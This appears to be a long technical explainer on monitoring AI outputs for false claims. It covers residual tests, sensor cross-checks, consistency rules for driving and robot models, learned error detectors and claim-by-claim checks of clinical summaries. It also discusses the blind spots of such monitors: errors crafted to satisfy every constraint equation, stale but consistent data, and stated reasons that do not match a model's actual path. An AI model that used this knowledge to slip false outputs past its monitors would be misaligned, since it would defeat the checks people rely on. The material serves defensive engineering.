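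$$\min_{\hat{y}} \sum_i \frac{(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{y}_{\text{in}} = \hat{y}_{1} + \hat{y}_{2}$$

Here $y_i$ are the original values and $\hat{y}_i$ the adjusted ones. The AI's estimate falls by 2.36 to 101.64, and the outflows rise by 0.92 each, to 61.12 and 40.52. The monitor then divides each adjustment by its own standard deviation, and the value with the *largest normalised residual* is considered the most likely to be wrong. All three residuals are 3.93 here because a single balance supplies only one piece of evidence about the three values and cannot distinguish between them. Reconciliation has also spread the error into the outflows. *Modelling Power Network* describes the same effect in a 2017 study of a simulated grid, where a gross error at one node distorted the estimates at three neighbouring nodes.

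An independent meter on the inlet resolves the question. It reads 99.6 m³/h, with an assumed standard deviation of 0.5 m³/h. The normalised residuals are then 4.8 for the AI, 2.8 for the inlet meter and 1.3 for each outflow meter. The monitor removes the AI's estimate because it has the largest residual, then repeats the test. The inlet meter and the outflows now differ by 0.2 m³/h, well within their scatter, and the reconciled inflow is 99.7 m³/h. The AI could still be right, but only if the inlet meter and the outflow side were both wrong by nearly the same amount.

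The order of the steps matters because the inlet meter's 2.8 also exceeds 2.58, the 1 per cent limit for a single value, although nothing is wrong with the meter. A monitor that discarded every flagged value at once would have discarded the meter's reading along with the false claim.

Statistical significance also does not measure harm. A trivial error can fail the chi-square test if the meters are very precise, and a dangerous error can pass if they are poor, so the verdict still depends on the tolerance. The reconciled inflow has a standard deviation of 0.4 m³/h, so at 99 per cent confidence the AI's estimate is between 3.3 and 5.4 m³/h too high. The claim is false if the tolerance is 3 m³/h, unknown if it is 4, and true if it is 6.

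How much an extra meter can prove depends on its accuracy. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) lists the instruments of one chemical plant, whose flow meters have uncertainties ranging from ±0.06 per cent to ±15 per cent. If the inlet meter at the waterworks had an uncertainty of ±15 per cent, a reading of 99.6 would be consistent with any flow between about 85 and 115 m³/h, so it could not show that the AI's figure of 104 was wrong.

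### What happened on a real oil field

Sjulstad and colleagues, who work for Solution Seeker, which makes the software, applied normalised residuals to live data from the Norwegian field. Each well had three estimates of its oil flow, from a physical meter, the simulation, and a machine-learning model trained on production data.

When the simulation reported no flow in 2021, the test flagged all three estimates. It identified the right well but not the faulty estimate, so the software needed extra rules to identify and remove the simulation. In November 2022 the test again flagged all three. On 13 November the simulation scored 8.7, the machine-learning model 5.1 and the meter 4.1. The engineers now know that the simulation, which had the highest score, was faulty, but the extra rules could not identify it at the time, so the reconciled flow still included all three estimates.

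The AI model was at fault in January 2023, when a well entered conditions rare in the training data. This time the test correctly flagged only the model, but it was a day late and missed the error on the days before and after. Sjulstad and colleagues attribute the misses to strict alarm limits, with significance levels between 1 and 0.01 per cent. The software also works with 24-hour averages. A day's delay may be tolerable for dividing oil revenue between owners, but a controller that acts on the estimate every minute would need a faster test. The three cases are selected examples, and the developers acknowledge that they have not yet shown a general benefit statistically.

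### Two sensors reveal a conflict, three can locate it

The Boeing 737 MAX had two vanes, one on either side of the nose, to measure the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A flight-control function called MCAS used only one of them and pushed the nose down when its reading was too high. On 29 October 2018, the left vane of Lion Air flight 610 read about 21° too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The review by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that a repair shop had miscalibrated the vane and that nobody noticed. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, again after a false reading from one vane, and 157 people died.

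MCAS was conventional software, and the false angle came from a sensor fault. But MCAS acted on that angle without checking it against the other vane, much as a controller may act on an AI's claim without checking it against an available reference. The two vanes on the Lion Air flight disagreed by about 21° from the take-off run until the end of the recording. Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major" rather than "hazardous", so it did not have to perform the detailed failure analysis that could have exposed the dependence on one vane.

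According to the FAA, the revised software compares the readings from the two vanes and stops MCAS from using them if they differ by more than 5.5°. This prevents the false command but also makes MCAS unavailable, because two conflicting readings are not enough to determine which is correct. The European regulator, EASA, first pressed for a third sensor. According to Aviation Week's *Enhanced Angle-Of-Attack System Set For 737-10 Flight Tests*, it then accepted Boeing's commitment to develop a "synthetic" sensor that uses other data.

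Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five monitors that compare each angle-of-attack vane's behaviour with what is physically expected. As the nose rises at take-off, a vane should swing briefly to a high angle, then settle near zero once the aircraft has gained speed. A vane that a bird has hit may jump to a very high angle and lose its anti-ice current. If a vane fails a test, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and the pilots see whether the left or right vane has failed. Because the monitors check each vane against limits for the current operating mode, they can identify a faulty one without a third vane to outvote it.

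FlightGlobal reports that EASA found no formal requirement for a third physical sensor and considers the revised design more robust, although a failure may disable some of the speed-trim function. Boeing says that its engineers searched several million flight records and that the monitors would have caught every angle-of-attack failure in them. That is a strong result, but it comes from the manufacturer and covers only past failures, and Boeing gives no figure for false alarms. The FAA has since certified the 737 MAX 10 with the new system, and AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* reports that airlines must update their existing 737 MAX aircraft by October 2029.

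With three sensors of the same kind, a simple vote is often enough. The monitor takes the median and flags any sensor that is too far from it. For readings of 99.6, 99.8 and 104.0, the median is 99.8. If only one sensor is faulty, the median always stays within the range of the other two readings. But if two vanes freeze in the same position, the median is their frozen reading, and the monitor can flag the vane that still works.

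A satellite-navigation receiver can check for faulty signals by using more satellites than it needs to compute its position. It has to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and the error of its clock. Signals from four satellites always yield an exact solution, even if one of them is wrong, so the receiver cannot detect the error. A fifth satellite adds an extra equation that can expose a conflict. With a sixth, the receiver can leave out each satellite in turn and find the one whose removal restores agreement. This method, called *receiver autonomous integrity monitoring*, assumes that faults are rare enough to affect only one satellite at a time. A transmitter that imitates a complete and consistent set of signals can defeat it.

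The receiver also calculates a *protection level*, a bound on the position error that the test could overlook at a stated small probability. If this exceeds the limit for the current operation, the receiver warns the user even when all the signals agree. The same calculation is useful for other monitors. In the waterworks, the single balance with its 1 per cent limit overlooks an inflow error of 5.2 m³/h once in 100 checks:

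$$(2.58 + 2.33) \times 1.07 \approx 5.2$$

The factor 2.58 comes from the alarm limit and 2.33 from the accepted miss rate of 1 per cent. The balance alone therefore cannot enforce a tolerance of 3 m³/h, even if its checks repeatedly pass.

### Comparing a claim with a prediction

A Kalman filter, the standard algorithm for tracking a changing quantity, can test each new claim against its own prediction. It uses its last estimate and the equations of motion to predict the next value $\hat{z}$, with variance $P$. A new claim $z$ with variance $R$ passes the *gate* if

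$$\frac{(z - \hat{z})^2}{P + R} \le 6.63$$

The gate applies the chi-square test again, with the filter's prediction as the reference. Suppose the filter predicts that the car ahead will be 30 metres away, with a standard deviation of 0.6 metres, and the perception model's reports have a standard deviation of 0.8 metres. The variances $P = 0.36$ and $R = 0.64$ then sum to 1, and the gate extends about 2.6 metres either side of the prediction. The filter rejects a report of 33 metres. It accepts a report of 32 metres and moves the estimate to 30.7 metres, because it gives the report a weight of $P/(P+R) = 0.36$. An error that grows slowly enough can therefore keep shifting the estimate without failing the test.

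The filter has a more basic weakness if the perception model is its only source. Its predictions come from the model's earlier outputs, so the gate tests whether new outputs are consistent with earlier ones, not whether they are correct. If a track starts from a false position, the gate may reject the correct reports that follow. A filter needs a rule for repeated rejections, such as starting a second track from the rejected values and using another sensor to decide between the two.

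### Checking a camera against lidar or radar

Vehicles can obtain a better reference from a sensor that works on a different physical principle. To check a camera-based estimate that a car is 20 metres ahead, the monitor projects the lidar points into the camera image and selects those inside the model's bounding box for the car. It removes points from the road and the background, takes the median range of the rest and computes the residual between that median and the 20-metre estimate.

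A bounding box with no lidar points in it is hard to judge. In clear air, a car at 20 metres would return many points, so their absence contradicts the claim that a car is there. If fog cuts the lidar's range below 20 metres, the claim is merely unsupported, because even a real car would return no points.

The comparison also requires both sensors to use the same coordinates. If the camera is mounted 1° off, an object at 50 metres appears 0.87 metres to one side, which is nearly enough to put it in the wrong lane. Unlike random scatter, this error does not shrink when the monitor averages many readings, so finding it requires a separate measurement. After the 737 MAX accidents, the FAA required airlines to hold each vane at known angles with a test fixture and verify the readings before the aircraft returned to service. The vane's manufacturer also added a final independent check to its repair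 manual to ensure that repairs had not introduced a bias.

Time alignment can matter just as much. If a car approaches an obstacle at 10 m/s and the camera image is 0.1 seconds older than the lidar scan, the ranges differ by a metre even if both sensors are perfect. That metre is the largest overestimate the range requirement allows. Delays also matter in slow processes. If the flow into the waterworks rises by 1 m³/h each minute and the outflow readings arrive three minutes late, the residual is 3 m³/h, which exceeds the chi-square test's limit of about 2.75 and raises a false alarm. Each reading should therefore carry the time it was measured, not the time it arrived, and the monitor should align all readings to a common time before subtracting them.

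Even with perfect alignment, the sensors measure different properties. Radar measures closing speed directly and works in fog, but it has difficulty separating objects that are close together. Lidar gives precise ranges but can miss glass. Of the three, only a camera can read a traffic light, but its image of a life-size pedestrian on a poster may look like a real person. Lidar can show that the poster is flat, so it is a useful reference for checking whether a pedestrian is present, but not for checking the colour of the light.

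### How independent are the checks?

*LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference* (2026) concludes from earlier work on industrial plants that nobody can correct a measurement from its own channel alone. Correction requires evidence from outside that channel, which is less useful if its source can fail for the same reason.

Suppose two checks each miss 1 per cent of hallucinations. If their misses are independent, both miss the same hallucination in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of cases, or 0.01 per cent. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each check's misses come from a cause that disables both. With $p$ for the miss rate and $\beta$ for the share of misses with a common cause, the probability that both miss is

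$$\beta p + \left[(1-\beta)p\right]^2 = 0.0005 + 0.00009 \approx 0.0006$$

The combined miss rate of the two checks is about 0.06 per cent, six times the rate for two independent checks. Nearly all of it comes from the common cause. Adding a third check with the same weakness would reduce the rate only to 0.05 per cent, whereas three independent checks would miss 0.0001 per cent. When a shared cause accounts for most misses, money is better spent on removing it than on another copy of the same sensor.

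The first Ariane 5 rocket is an extreme case of redundant sensors failing together. It had two identical units that measured its attitude and motion, one active and one on standby. On 4 June 1996, about 37 seconds after the start of engine ignition, the standby unit shut down, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces both shutdowns to the same design decisions. The software, carried over from Ariane 4, converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number was too large, and the specification required a unit to shut down after any such error.

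The active unit then transmitted a diagnostic pattern. The main computer interpreted it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke up. For this type of error $\beta$ was 100 per cent, because a design error is present in every copy, so the backup offered no protection. The Inquiry Board found that the programme had concentrated on random hardware failures, for which an identical spare is a sensible remedy.

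The developers identified seven variables that might overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three, including horizontal velocity, unprotected because they believed that these were physically limited or had a large margin. That was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4, but it built up five times as fast on Ariane 5. The units' specification and tests did not include the new trajectory. A physical range therefore has to come from the current operating domain, and engineers should derive it again when they reuse a component.

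Shared causes of error are often harder to spot than identical software. The three flow estimates in the Norwegian oil field come from different methods, yet Sjulstad and colleagues note that the physical meter and the simulation both rely on the properties of the fluid. Engineers also tune the simulation to match real measurements. A wrong assumption about the fluid could shift both estimates in the same direction, but the standard test assumes their errors are independent. The same could happen at the waterworks. If engineers trained the AI on readings from the inlet meter, the model has learned any bias in that meter, so agreement between the two is no evidence against the bias.

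An assessor can start by listing what each reference depends on, including its power supply, clock, mounting, software, calibration equipment, training data and the weather, since rain can impair a camera and a lidar at the same time. The assessor can then disturb each shared item in a test and see whether both checks fail. Counting joint misses gives the most direct evidence, but it takes many trials. In 10,000 injected hallucinations, the two independent checks would both miss about one, and the pair with the common cause would both miss about six. A few hundred trials would probably show no joint misses for either pair.

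### Errors that satisfy every equation

Some false claims leave no residual. If a program at the waterworks swaps the labels of the two outlets, it reports 39.6 for the one that carries 60.2 and vice versa, but the total is still 99.8. If the AI overestimates the inflow by 4.2 and one outflow meter is also 4.2 too high, the balance closes as well. In general, a set of constraints $Ay = 0$ cannot detect any error $e$ for which $Ae = 0$, because

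$$A(y + e) = Ay$$

An attacker who knows the equations can construct such an error deliberately. Old data can also pass the check, because yesterday's inflow and outflows balanced when they were measured. In the power-grid tests by Bahi and Masrur, most messages that were out of date but consistent with each other went undetected.

To catch these errors, the monitor needs information from outside the equations. More precise meters do not help with any of them. Time stamps and sequence numbers expose old data. To detect swapped labels, an operator can partly close one valve and see which reading falls. Active tests like this are useful because a false but consistent set of numbers is unlikely to reproduce the change they create.

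Other claims have no reference. A simple way to find them is to remove the AI's claim from the list of values and try to calculate it from the rest. The inflow can be calculated from the balance if both outlets have meters, but not if the second outlet's meter is missing. The second outflow must then be calculated using the AI's claimed inflow, which gives 43.8 m³/h if the AI claims 104.0 and 39.4 if it claims 99.6. Both claims pass the balance check, and the calculated outflow may look like confirmation to anyone who does not know it was derived from the claim.

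Sjulstad and colleagues point out that installing meters at every useful point in an oil field is usually not physically or economically feasible. No sensor measures some things, such as whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road, and a claim in a medical summary has to be checked against a document rather than a physical law. Where AI changes control logic directly, CISA recommends safety thresholds, alternative sensor output or points at which a person can intervene.

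If the waterworks cannot install the second outflow meter, it can still use the weakest constraint in the table, which is that the pump cannot deliver more than 150 m³/h. The operators can keep enough free space in the basin for that inflow, whatever the AI reports.

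## Checking perception, estimation and control outputs for consistency

A monitor can compare an AI's outputs with one another even when nothing outside the AI can confirm them. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) explains that a running system cannot directly detect a phantom object, a missed object or a wrong label. But it can detect when two outputs contradict each other. If the object list shows a car in the lane and the plan assumes a clear lane, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement between outputs is much weaker evidence that they are correct, since both can share the same error.

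### Consistency over time

The simplest check matches detected objects across successive frames and applies a rule about how each object may change. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, wrote such rules as programs of at most 60 lines. One rule allows an object to appear or disappear only once within a set period, such as a second. A car that vanishes for one frame and returns breaks the rule, and so does a phantom object that lasts only a few frames. Another rule, for a model that classifies heart rhythms, says the classification must not switch to another rhythm and back within 30 seconds, because cardiology guidelines require at least that much signal to detect atrial fibrillation.

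For each of six rules, the researchers checked 50 randomly chosen alarms by hand. Between 88 and 100 per cent pointed to a real error by the model. The model made some of these errors with more confidence than it had in over 90 per cent of its detections, so a monitor that flagged only low-confidence detections would have missed them. The study did not measure how many errors the rules missed. An object that the model never detects breaks no rule, and neither does a persistent phantom, such as the one that lasted 19 seconds in the tests by Kaul and colleagues.

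The flicker rule raises its alarm only when the car returns, because cars also disappear normally when they leave the camera's view. This delay must be shorter than the time before harm occurs. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracker, which carries objects over from earlier frames, drops a stationary car after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. At an assumed ten frames a second, a monitor that reacts when the tracker drops the car has half a second left before the crash.

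A rule on the detector's raw output can react sooner. One example in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) requires that once the detector reports a pedestrian with a probability above 0.8, the probability must stay at or above 0.7 for the next second. This rule can raise an alarm at the first frame below 0.7, but it also does so when a real pedestrian walks behind a van.

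Plans can be compared over time as well. A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Robots that use one typically plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first part and plan again, so successive plans overlap. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, score the disagreement in the overlap:

$$s = \frac{1}{D(H-R)} \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{1}{v_d} \sum_{i=1}^{H-R} \left| a^{\text{old}}_{R+i,d} - a^{\text{new}}_{i,d} \right|$$

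Here $H$ is the number of planned steps, $R$ is the number executed before replanning, and $a$ is the planned position of the gripper in $D = 3$ coordinates. Dividing by $v_d$, the amount of movement in coordinate $d$, makes a one-centimetre disagreement count for more in slow, precise work than in a fast swing.

A single change of plan can be sensible, so the monitor smooths the score, giving a weight of 0.9 to the previous average and 0.1 to the new value. A sudden, lasting disagreement therefore takes seven planning cycles to have half its full effect on the smoothed score. The check requires no extra plans, but it misses a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because its plans are consistent with each other.

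### Comparing a plan with the object list

A monitor can check a planned path against the object list by computing where the vehicle and each object will be at successive moments and looking for overlaps. It reports the time and place of the first conflict within one planning cycle. Chakraborty and colleagues describe Agent-Driver, a driving system in which a language model must revise its path if it would collide with a detected object. However, the planner usually works from the same list, so if the detector misses a car, the planner doesn't account for it and the monitor finds no conflict.

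A cruder version ignores the planned path and looks for objects anywhere the car could soon be. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, tested one such check on 100 plans that Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo 1.5 made in simulation. The check raises an alarm if another road user is inside the area the car could reach within two seconds. At 10 m/s, this area is 20 metres long and widens by 6 metres on each side. The check flagged four of the nine unsafe plans and 33 of the 91 safe ones. Some of the false alarms probably came from vehicles the planned path would have avoided.

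As with two sensors, a conflict between components does not show which one is wrong. To address this in Baidu's Apollo driving software, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, used 18 tests that compare the outputs of its camera, lidar and radar detectors and of the module that merges them. An algorithm then infers which faults best explain the pattern of failed tests. In simulation, it correctly judged 96.7 per cent of the possible output faults to be present or absent. A simple rule that always blames the component with the lower reliability ranking reached 94.7 per cent, but was better at identifying the faulty module (85.6 against 83.0 per cent). These differences are small for only 165 test cases, so a fixed ranking is a reasonable place to start.

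### Simulating an action before it happens

Another check takes the proposed action, the estimated state and a model of how the machine moves, and predicts what would follow. The stopping-distance test for the warehouse robot is a simple case. Or gives a general form, in which each safety limit $k$ is a function $c_k(a, s)$ that is positive when action $a$ in state $s$ would break the limit. The monitor computes the worst case over the set $U$ of states that the evidence allows:

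$$q(a) = \max_{s \in U} \max_k c_k(a, s)$$

If $q$ is positive, the monitor blocks the action or replaces it with the nearest safe one. The warehouse robot could slow from 1.2 to 1.04 m/s so that it could stop within the 0.8 metres of reliable clearance. It would have to slow further as it approached the pallet.

A formula like this adds almost no delay, but simulating many possible futures can be too slow for the controller. The check typically fails when its starting point is wrong, as with the warehouse robot's outdated map, and the set $U$ does not allow for the error.

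A monitor can also compare the predicted result of an action with the actual result. The wheel-slip check that stopped the Cruise car worked roughly like this, since a wheel should not spin freely on an ordinary road. Such a check can show that the machine acted on a false premise, but only after the action has begun. Seligmann and colleagues add that versions that predict future camera images need another trained model, take a lot of computation and are noisy.

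### Comparing the stated reason with the action

Some driving models write a short reason before they produce a path, such as "slow down for the red traffic light". A monitor can check whether the path matches the text, but it needs the shape of the road as well as the path's coordinates. In one case from Yu and colleagues, the text described a nudge to the left, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading because the road curved right. Relative to the lane, the car had moved from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it, so the path matched the text.

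The researchers collected 150 pairs of reasons and paths from Alpamayo 1.5. Human annotators rejected 50 of the reasons, mostly because the scene did not support them. Among the remaining 100 pairs, they found 26 in which the path did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Language models then tried to find these 26. Given only the path's coordinates, Claude Opus 5.5 caught 18 and wrongly flagged 15 of the 74 consistent pairs. Given positions relative to the lane, it caught 21 and wrongly flagged four.

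Speed is a problem, because the car makes a new plan every tenth of a second. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash typically took 3.75 seconds per check, during which the car would make about 38 plans. The study did not time Opus 5.5. Jev 1.14, which returns probabilities instead of writing text, took about 0.1 seconds and caught 23 of the 26 inconsistencies, but also flagged 22 consistent pairs. With a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, waiting for two flags in a row before raising an alarm increased the share of correct alarms from 58 to 88 per cent, but reduced the share of inconsistencies caught from 88 to 60 per cent.

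Nine of the 100 pairs had unsafe paths. Seven of these paths were inconsistent with their stated reasons, and the lane-based monitor flagged all seven. The other two matched their stated reasons. These numbers are small, and one person labelled most of the pairs. The monitor's task was also easier because people had already removed the unreliable reasons, which a car would have to do itself.

It is also unclear how much the written reason determines the path. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) changed the decision in the written reason and measured how far the path moved. For Alpamayo 1.5, it moved 14 to 19 per cent as far as it did when the cameras were blanked. Removing the text affected two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, more than changing its meaning did. *CausalDriveBench*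 (2026) reports that inserting an instruction to brake hard, turn or accelerate as the reason barely changed the path as long as the model had camera images or the car's recent motion. According to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), some models derive the text and the path separately from the same visual features.

In such a model, the text is a second output and does not explain the first. A conflict between them still reveals an error, but agreement is weak evidence that they are correct, because both may come from the same misreading of the image.

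The two studies of Alpamayo 1.5 seem to disagree about how often its paths match its statements. Yu and colleagues found that 74 per cent of paths matched their reliable reasons. Manalu and colleagues looked only at statements about going left or right, and found that the path ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 cases, about what chance would produce. They judged the side from the end point of the path, so curves like the one in the nudge example may account for part of the difference. By the same measure, AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 66 of 74 cases on the same dataset. Curves would have affected AutoVLA's result less if its statements were mostly about full turns.

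### Harmless changes to the input

Rewording a question or slightly brightening an image should not change the answer. A monitor can run the model on several such versions of an input and measure how much the answers differ. *Behavioural Self-Monitoring for Autonomous Earth Observation Agents* (Mousist, 2026) uses this idea in the *attribute reliability monitor* (ARM), which decides separately for each kind of claim whether a system should keep using claims of that kind. The test model estimates what share of each thermal satellite image is water, cloud, ice or snow, land, and two kinds of cloud shadow.

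ARM asks for these shares with six differently worded prompts. For each attribute, it computes the disagreement across the 15 possible pairs of answers $p_i$ and $p_j$:

$$e = \sqrt{\frac{1}{15} \sum_{i<j} (p_i - p_j)^2}$$

If five answers give 20 per cent cloud and one gives 50, five pairs differ by 0.3 and $e$ is 0.17. ARM converts $e$ into $z$, the number of standard deviations above its average on clean images, and adds up the excess over time:

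$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.25)$$

The method raises an alarm when $S$ passes 14.54. If disagreement stays one standard deviation above normal, $S$ grows by 0.75 per image and triggers the alarm at the 20th image. If it stays three standard deviations above normal, the alarm comes at the sixth. The method is therefore better suited to detecting gradual deterioration, such as an ageing sensor, than a single false claim. It also requires running the model six times for every image.

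Mousist tested ARM on 135 image sections with increasingly strong artificial stripes, and separately with increasing blur. With stripes, the average error for ice and snow rose from 2.7 to 20.3 percentage points, and ARM suspended that attribute at the second of five levels. The error for clouds rose from 12.8 to 15.0 points without triggering an alarm. With blur, ARM suspended ice and snow, although the error had fallen from 2.7 to 2.5 points by the end of the test.

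Another limit is that ARM initially trusted Land, even though Land's average error was 18.3 points on clean images. The monitor treats the disagreement on clean images as normal and checks only for increases. The results are also preliminary, because the 135 sections overlap and come from only 15 scenes.

Engineers can run the opposite test before deployment by changing something that should affect the output. Manalu and colleagues edited camera images to remove the object cited in a model's explanation of its planned path. The new explanations no longer mentioned the object, but the new paths did not always match the manoeuvres described in those explanations.

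### Ensembles and repeated sampling

An *ensemble* is a group of models that perform the same task, usually with the same training data but different random starting values. The monitor gives all of them the same input and measures the spread of their outputs. Suppose five models estimate the distance to the car ahead at 16.1, 15.8, 16.0, 16.3 and 15.8 metres. The mean is 16.0 metres and the standard deviation is only 0.2 metres, so the estimate looks reliable. If the car is 14.5 metres away, all five are wrong by more than the 1-metre tolerance in the range requirement.

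The estimate of model $k$ can be written as

$$\hat{d}_k = d + b + e_k$$

where $d$ is the true distance, $b$ the error common to all the models and $e_k$ the individual error of model $k$. The spread depends only on the individual errors. Averaging reduces those errors but leaves $b$ unchanged, and no number of additional models with the same $b$ will reveal it.

The shared error often comes from the training data. If the labels gave the distance to the centre of each car instead of its rear bumper, every model would learn to overestimate the distance by about 2 metres. If the data contained no overturned lorries, all five models might mistake one for open road. This is a common-cause failure, like the software error in both of Ariane 5's units. Training each model on different data helps only if the datasets do not share the flaw.

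Repeated sampling checks the consistency of a single model's outputs. Many robot models choose their movements partly at random, so a monitor can request several plans for the same situation and measure how much they differ. A wide spread can reflect uncertainty in the model, but it can also occur when there are two good ways round an obstacle. The method cannot detect errors that the model makes every time, because they do not make the plans differ.

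The extra computation can also be prohibitive. *SAFE* (2025) reports that drawing ten plans instead of one slowed two robot models by factors of about 1.5 and 2.2, which the researchers considered too slow for real robots. Seligmann and colleagues could use only recordings to test methods that draw 32 samples. Comparing successive plans requires no extra sampling because the robot has already computed them.

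### Detectors that learn to recognise errors

A learned detector is a model that takes another model's outputs or *activations* (the intermediate numbers inside the network) as input and produces an error score. Its training data determines which errors it can recognise. *VLA-Scope* (2026) describes some robot detectors that learn from recorded runs labelled as successes or failures, and others that set their thresholds using only successful runs. Failed runs provide direct examples of errors, but collecting them is expensive and can be dangerous.

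Seligmann and colleagues avoid the need for failures by measuring how unusual the activations are. They record the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the activations $f$ on the robot's training data, then compute

$$D^2 = (f - \mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (f - \mu)$$

This distance has the same form as the chi-square statistic for several balances at the waterworks, with activations in place of residuals. Computing it requires access to the training data and took about an hour of preparation in the tests. The complete monitor raises an alarm if either this distance or the disagreement between successive plans is too large, and it added 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning cycle.

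Tests of the monitor used two robot models on six real tasks. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which equals 1 if some alarm threshold catches every failure without a false alarm. The monitor scored 0.96 and 0.98 for the two models on a stacking task, but only 0.63 for one of them on a task with cups. Combining checks did not always help. On a task with blocks, comparing plans scored 0.95 alone, while the combination scored 0.81, presumably because the activation check added false alarms.

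In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) trained a detector on the activations of a lidar-based driving perception model to flag when the model misses objects. They used 22,507 training frames, labelling each one in which the model had missed a road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide. These labels require people to mark the real objects first. The detector uses four frames spanning 1.5 seconds, and its final stage takes 0.16 milliseconds.

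The test set had 6,019 new frames, 918 of them with a miss. When a frame with a miss was paired at random with one without, the detector gave the frame with the miss a higher score about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A version that used only one frame reached 69 per cent. The perception model's own confidence did worse than guessing, probably because crowded scenes contain both more misses and more confident detections.

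To catch 95 per cent of the frames with a miss, the detector had to flag 76 per cent of the others. That means about 872 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones, so only 18 per cent of alarms were correct, barely more than the 15 per cent of all frames that contained a miss. Alarms were also too frequent for a car to brake at each one. The absence of an alarm was more informative, because only about 4 per cent of frames without one contained a miss. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend the detector as a supplement to other evidence.

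### Which errors each check can detect

| Check | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for successive frames | Flickering objects, brief phantoms, changes of class | Objects never detected, lasting phantoms, constant position errors |
| Overlap of successive plans | Erratic replanning | A steady plan that is wrong |
| Plan against object list | A path through a detected object | A path through an undetected object |
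| Action against simulated consequence | An action that would break a safety limit in the estimated state | A dangerous action that looks safe because the estimated state is false |
| Stated reason against action | A path that does not carry out the stated manoeuvre | An unsafe path that matches its stated reason |
| Harmless input changes | Answers that vary with wording or image quality | The same wrong answer to every version |
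| Ensemble | Individual errors of single models | Errors that all the models learned from the same data |
| Repeated sampling | Indecision between different actions | Errors that the model repeats every time |
| Learned detector | Errors like those in its training data, or unusual activations | New kinds of error that leave the activations looking normal |

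## Checking language-model outputs

Most of the checks so far compare numbers or positions, which a program can do by subtraction. Text mixes numbers with diagnoses, dates and plans, so a monitor first has to split it into claims that it can check one at a time. The monitor then records how certain each claim sounds, finds relevant evidence, and judges whether that evidence supports or contradicts the claim. It also recomputes every number and unit with ordinary code.

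### A gentamicin summary, claim by claim

Suppose a patient's record gives a weight of 60 kg, a prescription for 300 mg of the antibiotic gentamicin once daily, and no allergies. A language model's summary describes a 60 kg patient with normal kidney function and no allergies who takes 300 mg of gentamicin three times daily.

| Claim | What the record contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The patient weighs 60 kg | 60 kg | Supported |
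| The patient has no allergies | No allergies | Supported |
| Each dose of gentamicin is 300 mg | 300 mg | Supported |
| The patient takes it three times daily | Once daily | Contradicted |
| Kidney function is normal | Nothing | Unsupported |

Ordinary code then works out the daily dose per kilogram:

$$\frac{3 \times 300 \text{ mg}}{60 \text{ kg}} = 15 \text{ mg/kg}$$

If the hospital's protocol allows at most 7 mg/kg a day (a limit assumed for this example), the dose in the summary also exceeds the limit. The recorded prescription comes to 5 mg/kg, which is within it.

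Checking the summary against the record and checking the dose against the protocol limit catch different errors. If the summary wrongly listed 400 mg once daily, the dose would be 6.7 mg/kg, which is within the limit, so only the check against the record would catch the error. If someone had typed the wrong frequency into the record, the summary would match it, and only the limit check would catch the error.

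The code should also reject any number that arrives without a unit. If another system stores weight in pounds and sends only the number 132, code that assumes kilograms calculates 900/132 = 6.8 mg/kg and misses the overdose.

The kidney claim needs support because a doctor might rely on it when deciding whether to continue gentamicin, which leaves the body through the kidneys and can damage them. An "unsupported" verdict is reliable only if the monitor searches the record thoroughly. A monitor that looks only for the word "kidney" will miss the result of a creatinine test, a common blood test of kidney function.

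### What can get lost in the splitting

Splitting a sentence into claims that are too small can hide an error. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a consultation in which the doctor allowed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, a maximum of 4,000 mg daily. The AI scribe recorded 500 mg up to four times daily, a maximum of 2,000 mg. Both "500 mg" and "four times a day" occur in the conversation, so a monitor that checks them separately finds support for each. For dosing instructions, the monitor also needs to check the daily total.

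Notes can also overstate how certain something is. In the same study, notes recorded a heart tracing as done when the patient still had to book it, and a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. Some notes of telephone consultations reported a physical examination, although the patient had only described the symptoms. The monitor has to keep the source of each statement along with its content, because "the patient reports a rash" and "examination shows a rash" are different claims.

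A monitor has to search the whole conversation for evidence. In one case, a clinician proposed a thumb splint, immediately retracted it and chose a wrist brace, but the note recorded the thumb splint as applied. A monitor that stops at the first matching sentence would take the proposal as support for the note and miss the retraction.

### Judging claims against the evidence

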